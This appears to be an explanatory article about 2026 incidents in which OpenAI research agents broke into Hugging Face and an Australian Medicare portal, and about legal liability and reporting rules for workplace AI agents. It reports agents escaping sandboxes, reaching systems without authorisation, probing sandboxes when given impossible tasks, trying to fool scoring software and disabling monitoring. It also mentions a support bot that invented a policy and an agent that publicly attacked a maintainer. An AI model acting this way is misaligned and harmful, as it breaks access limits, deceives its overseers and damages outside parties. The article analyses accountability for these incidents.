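Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by itself, KQED reported, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. An unrelated alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the agents had first got into the production systems, and told the public a day later.

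OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken over an internal software service and shut it down, but testing resumed two days later. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but it also suggests that the attack was preventable.

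On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use of the research model. It later said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August, after a coalition of states wrote to the company demanding more transparency.

### The Medicare portal

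The Australian case began when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, early on 19 June Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

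The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of the portal's program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. In all, OpenAI's model reached four Australian government systems that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI waited 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff read it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

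Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October.

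PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise an incident like this one. Earlier notice would have helped less if it had gone to the same inbox, which staff checked once a day.

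The review recommended that the government consider making AI companies report such incidents by a deadline. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but his acceptance created no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government hopes to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### What carries over to the workplace

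The agents in both cases lacked safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI later reran the hacking exercises with the instructions and software that surround its Codex product, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its earlier level. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. They measure behaviour only on hacking exercises, so they don't show how often a café chain's procurement agent, for example, would access systems it shouldn't.

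The agents' reactions to impossible tasks are more relevant to office work. Of ExploitGym's 898 exercises, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let an agent work on an exercise, the more likely the agent was to start probing its sandbox.

The same thing had happened on 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete from files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access and couldn't open them. It kept trying for a long time, then attempted to break into an internal software service to get a connection. Office tasks are often blocked in similar ways, by expired links, locked folders or colleagues on leave. A firm should therefore make it easy for an agent to report that it can't finish, and look closely at jobs that run much longer than usual.

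OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. California's attorney general refers to "80 known incidents". These counts aren't based on a shared definition of an incident, so they are weak evidence of whether the problem is growing or which company has the worst record.

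There are fewer public cases in which an agent that anyone could buy or download harmed an outside party, and none closely matches an office agent making a mistake in another firm's systems.

- In April 2025 an AI support agent at Cursor, which makes a code editor, told customers about a limit on devices that didn't exist. Some cancelled their subscriptions before the company apologised.
- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. People chose the targets, so this was misuse of an agent and not an accident.
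- In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Shambaugh couldn't tell who owned the agent.

Smaller accidents have probably happened without becoming public. If an agent sends a supplier the wrong order, the two firms usually have good reason to settle it privately.

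### Who pays for 80,000 cups?

Suppose the café chain's agent orders 80,000 cups instead of 8,000 under Priya's login. At 10 cents a cup, the 72,000 extra cups cost $7,200. No court seems to have decided a case quite like this, but American contract law has had rules for automated orders since long before language models.

The main law on contracts made by electronic agents is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that a person uses to start an action or respond without a human reviewing it. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A federal law from 2000 similarly protects such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

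The café chain therefore starts from a weak position, because it can't escape the order by pointing out that no employee approved it. The model law lets someone undo certain errors made while dealing with another firm's software, but only if a human made the error. Priya could have used this rule if she had typed the extra zero herself and the portal had given her no chance to correct it, but the rule doesn't cover her agent's error.

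#### Mistake

The chain's best argument rests on the ordinary law of mistake. A court can release a buyer from a seriously mistaken order if the seller had reason to know of the mistake, unless the buyer had accepted that risk. The supplier's sales agent had just agreed by email to 8,000 cups, so an order for 80,000 should have looked wrong.

But the email was in one system and the order in another, and perhaps no human saw either. Whose knowledge counts then? Singapore's highest court faced a similar question in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*, after trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, found that he hadn't been aware of any mistake, and held the buyers to the trades.

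That approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but nobody at the supplier wrote the sales agent's email or decided in advance how it would treat a tenfold order. A court might instead ask what a reasonable salesperson would have noticed while looking at the same records, which would help the café chain. That test would also give suppliers a reason to connect their email and order systems, or perhaps not to keep the emails.

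The supplier's losses also matter. If the cups are plain and it can resell the extra 72,000 for 6 cents each, it could claim roughly the $2,880 it lost. If it has already printed the chain's logo on them, it may be able to claim the full $7,200, and a judge will be less willing to cancel the order.

The misunderstanding over whether Friday meant dispatch or delivery would probably cost the café chain more. A seller usually owes compensation for lost business only if it had reason to foresee the loss when it made the contract. The procurement agent never mentioned the festival, so even if a court accepted the chain's reading, the chain might recover the price of some emergency cups but not the weekend's lost coffee sales.

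#### Agency

Under agency law, a company answers for people who act on its behalf. Software can't be an agent in this legal sense, because it isn't a person and can't owe anyone a duty. Courts can still reach much the same result by treating the software as a tool of the firm that uses it.

*Apparent authority* also helps the supplier. If a company leads others to believe that someone may place orders for it, it usually can't reject an order because of a limit it didn't disclose. The chain gave its agent Priya's login, and the supplier had no way to know that the agent was allowed to buy only 8,000 cups. Priya would normally owe nothing, since she was buying for her employer and the supplier knew it.

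*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal decision from February 2024, is the best-known case about a company that denied responsibility for its software. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, though the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

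The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt was also a consumer who had little reason to doubt the airline's website. A judge might expect a business buyer to check a surprising promise from a sales agent, especially if the promise would be expensive to keep. Still, a firm shouldn't count on being able to refuse a refund that its agent promised in writing.

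#### Negligence

Moffatt won because the airline had been negligent about the accuracy of what it told a customer. The café chain may have been negligent too, since it let an agent order cups with no limit on quantity.

American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If one order in 1,000 contains an extra zero, and each mistake costs the supplier $2,880, the expected loss is $2.88 per order. A confirmation message for unusually large orders costs far less, so leaving it out would be careless by this test. But the supplier could have added the same message to its portal, so a court might divide the blame.

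People further from the transaction have a harder time recovering their losses. Suppose the supplier's factory spends two days on the extra cups and a bakery's order arrives late. The bakery can claim against the supplier under their own contract, but probably not against the café chain. Most mistakes by office agents cause purely financial losses, and American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for these when nobody has suffered an injury or damage to property. In 2019 California's supreme court applied this rule to businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

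In California, neither the café chain nor the agent's developer could defend itself by arguing that the AI had acted autonomously. A state law has ruled out that defence since January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used the system. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that they didn't cause the harm or that somebody else was partly to blame.

### What the developer's contract leaves to the customer

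The café chain might reasonably want OpenAI or Anthropic to pay if the model simply added a zero, but the developers' contracts make that difficult. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individuals limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Its business agreement also used 12 months of payments as the general limit, and Anthropic's commercial terms were similar.

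Someone paying $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus could therefore recover at most $240. If the café chain had 20 Standard seats on ChatGPT Business at $25 a month each, it could recover at most $6,000, less than the cups cost. The chain would also have to show that OpenAI had broken the contract, which is hard because the contract warns that output may be wrong and makes the customer responsible for checking it.

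Both companies do promise to defend their business customers against copyright suits over a model's output. Such suits were buyers' main worry when they wanted AI for writing text. An agent that can place orders creates a different risk. A large customer with a good lawyer might get a developer to accept some of that risk, but a ten-person design studio won't.

The limits don't bind the supplier, an outside party that never agreed to them. In theory it could sue the developer for the whole loss. But because it has no contract with the developer, it would have to sue for negligence or over a defective product, and it would face the same obstacle as the bakery.

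The European Union has made it easier to sue over defective software. Its new product liability rules, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts order a company to disclose evidence. They cover people who suffer an injury, damage to personal property or the loss of personal data, but not business losses such as those of a supplier left with 72,000 paper cups.

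### Agents on sites that refuse them

The supplier might not want any agents in its portal. Amazon took that position in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Comet is a consumer product, but it enters websites much as a procurement agent does, through a real customer's account.

Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and, within a day of being blocked, released an update to get around the block. Perplexity replies that an agent working for a shopper has the shopper's permission to be on Amazon's site. It also suspects that Amazon mainly wants people to keep seeing its advertisements.

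In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent, Comet, out of password-protected Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had entered those accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, in breach of federal and Californian computer-access laws. The Ninth Circuit appeals court temporarily suspended her order later that month.

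An older decision by the same appeals court supports Amazon. In 2016 it ruled against Power Ventures, which collected Facebook users' data with their consent and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. But Perplexity has a reasonable point about competition. If a platform can exclude any agent it likes, Amazon could admit only its own shopping agent, and a supplier that also sold procurement software could do the same to the café chain.

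The dispute matters to firms because dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords. If the judge's reasoning stands, a supplier that has clearly told an agent's developer to stay out could sue even if the agent signs in with Priya's valid account. Amazon sued the developer rather than its own shoppers, so the café chain would be less likely to be sued than to lose its account for breaking the supplier's terms, perhaps in the middle of an order.

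Perplexity meant its agent to enter Amazon's site, whereas OpenAI says it never meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's. Computer-crime laws in the United States generally punish intentional access. A law that depends on intent is poorly suited to developers that were only careless, which is why reporting and safety rules matter. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* examines how Australia's criminal and privacy laws may apply when no human directed the access.

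### What public rules require

Several new laws deal with AI accidents, but most cover only companies that train the largest models. The table shows which laws would apply to an agent that a firm uses to handle invoices and orders.

| Rule | Who has to act | What it requires | Does it reach the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | No |
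| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large developers | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Developers and deploying firms | Records, human oversight and reports of serious incidents | Only if the firm also uses it for work such as hiring |
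| EU AI Act, transparency duty, since August 2026 | Developers | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | Yes, if it writes to people directly |
| EU data protection law | Mainly the deploying firm | Report most leaks of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours | Yes, if personal data leaks |

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers deaths and injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals one. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

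The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and probably cost far less than $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that it fits the deception category because the agents tried to fool the scoring software, though they did so during a test. KQED reported that the law did not cover the attack. The Medicare breach would be even harder to fit into one of the law's categories.

A broader definition wouldn't by itself have helped Services Australia. OpenAI's 29-day wait would have missed both the 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one, but these laws require developers to notify the state, not the victim. California also keeps the reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, so a company might never learn from them that an agent had entered its systems.

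New York will apply its rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might have asked why OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. Neither law helps the café chain's supplier in a dispute about cups.

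The EU's AI Act applies more directly to ordinary offices because it also regulates how firms use AI systems. Its high-risk category includes screening job applicants, evaluating employees and deciding who gets credit. A workplace agent that chases invoices falls outside this category, but if a manager asks the same agent to rank applicants, it may become a high-risk system. The firm would then have to keep the agent's logs for at least six months and assign someone to oversee it.

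Those duties were to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of the most powerful general models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

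Data protection law is older and gets less attention, but it probably covers more everyday accidents than any of these. If the design studio's agent sends one client's contact list to another client, EU law can require the studio to tell the regulator within 72 hours, and to tell the people on the list if the risk to them is high. The same rules apply when an employee sends the list.

### California's case against OpenAI

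On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco's state court over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that unreasonably interferes with public safety or other common rights. He also alleges that it deceived people with its promises about safety. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

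Bonta's case about the attack itself is fairly strong. He calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and OpenAI's own timeline shows that its staff had seen three warning signs before the break-in. He also cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). It points to the detailed reports it has published, the outside investigation it arranged and the safeguards it has strengthened. It also says it has to turn some safeguards off in tests to learn how dangerous its models are. This last argument is strong, because a developer that never ran such tests would know less about its models and might release a more dangerous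 one.

The argument that other labs have the same problem is weaker. Since a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, American courts have held that a whole industry can be careless. If every lab has agents that escape their sandboxes, that may be grounds for suing other labs too. The argument could still help OpenAI against the deception claim if the company's promises were no more confident than the evidence at the time justified.

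The nuisance claim is harder to predict. California courts used this theory to make paint companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes, but Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to extend it to a drug company's marketing of opioids. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed a few companies and not the public. Bonta has to persuade the court that the danger to everyone else is real and continuing, even though OpenAI shut down the research model in July.

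The suit could also lead other developers to publish less. Bonta complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of the problem, but much of his public evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. A law that made all developers report the same kinds of incident would remove the advantage of keeping quiet.

### What outside parties still can't demand

A victory for California wouldn't pay for Hugging Face's investigation or tell the next victim any sooner. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. An outside party that has lost money but no personal data generally has no right to:

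- prompt notice that somebody's agent has entered its systems or sent it a mistaken order
- the name of the firm or person responsible for the agent
- the agent's logs, or a promise that nobody will delete them
- an independent investigation.

The supplier can ask for all of these, and it can get some of them by suing. In an American lawsuit, it could demand the café chain's logs and probably the developer's. Few suppliers would hire a lawyer over $7,200, and they would need to know whom to sue. By then the records may be gone, unless the chain had reason to expect a lawsuit and so a duty to keep them.

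Even the Hugging Face investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher had a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact what they published, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy criticised OpenAI for claiming credit for an independent inquiry while restricting it so tightly, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Such powers seem right for a break-in involving several companies, but excessive for a minor error such as a wrong invoice.

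OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers, hosting services, deploying firms and users to secure the systems they control. Shared duties make sense, because a developer can't know that the café chain gave its agent Priya's password. They would also spread the blame for an accident, which would benefit OpenAI as a developer.

Business partners can agree on their own rules before legislators act. The supplier could use its portal's terms to require customers to register their agents, report a mistake within a day of finding it and keep the agent's logs for 90 days. The terms could also state who pays for an order more than twice the usual size if nobody has confirmed it. A large supplier could insist on these terms now, but a small one that sells most of its cups to a single café chain may have to accept whatever terms the chain offers.
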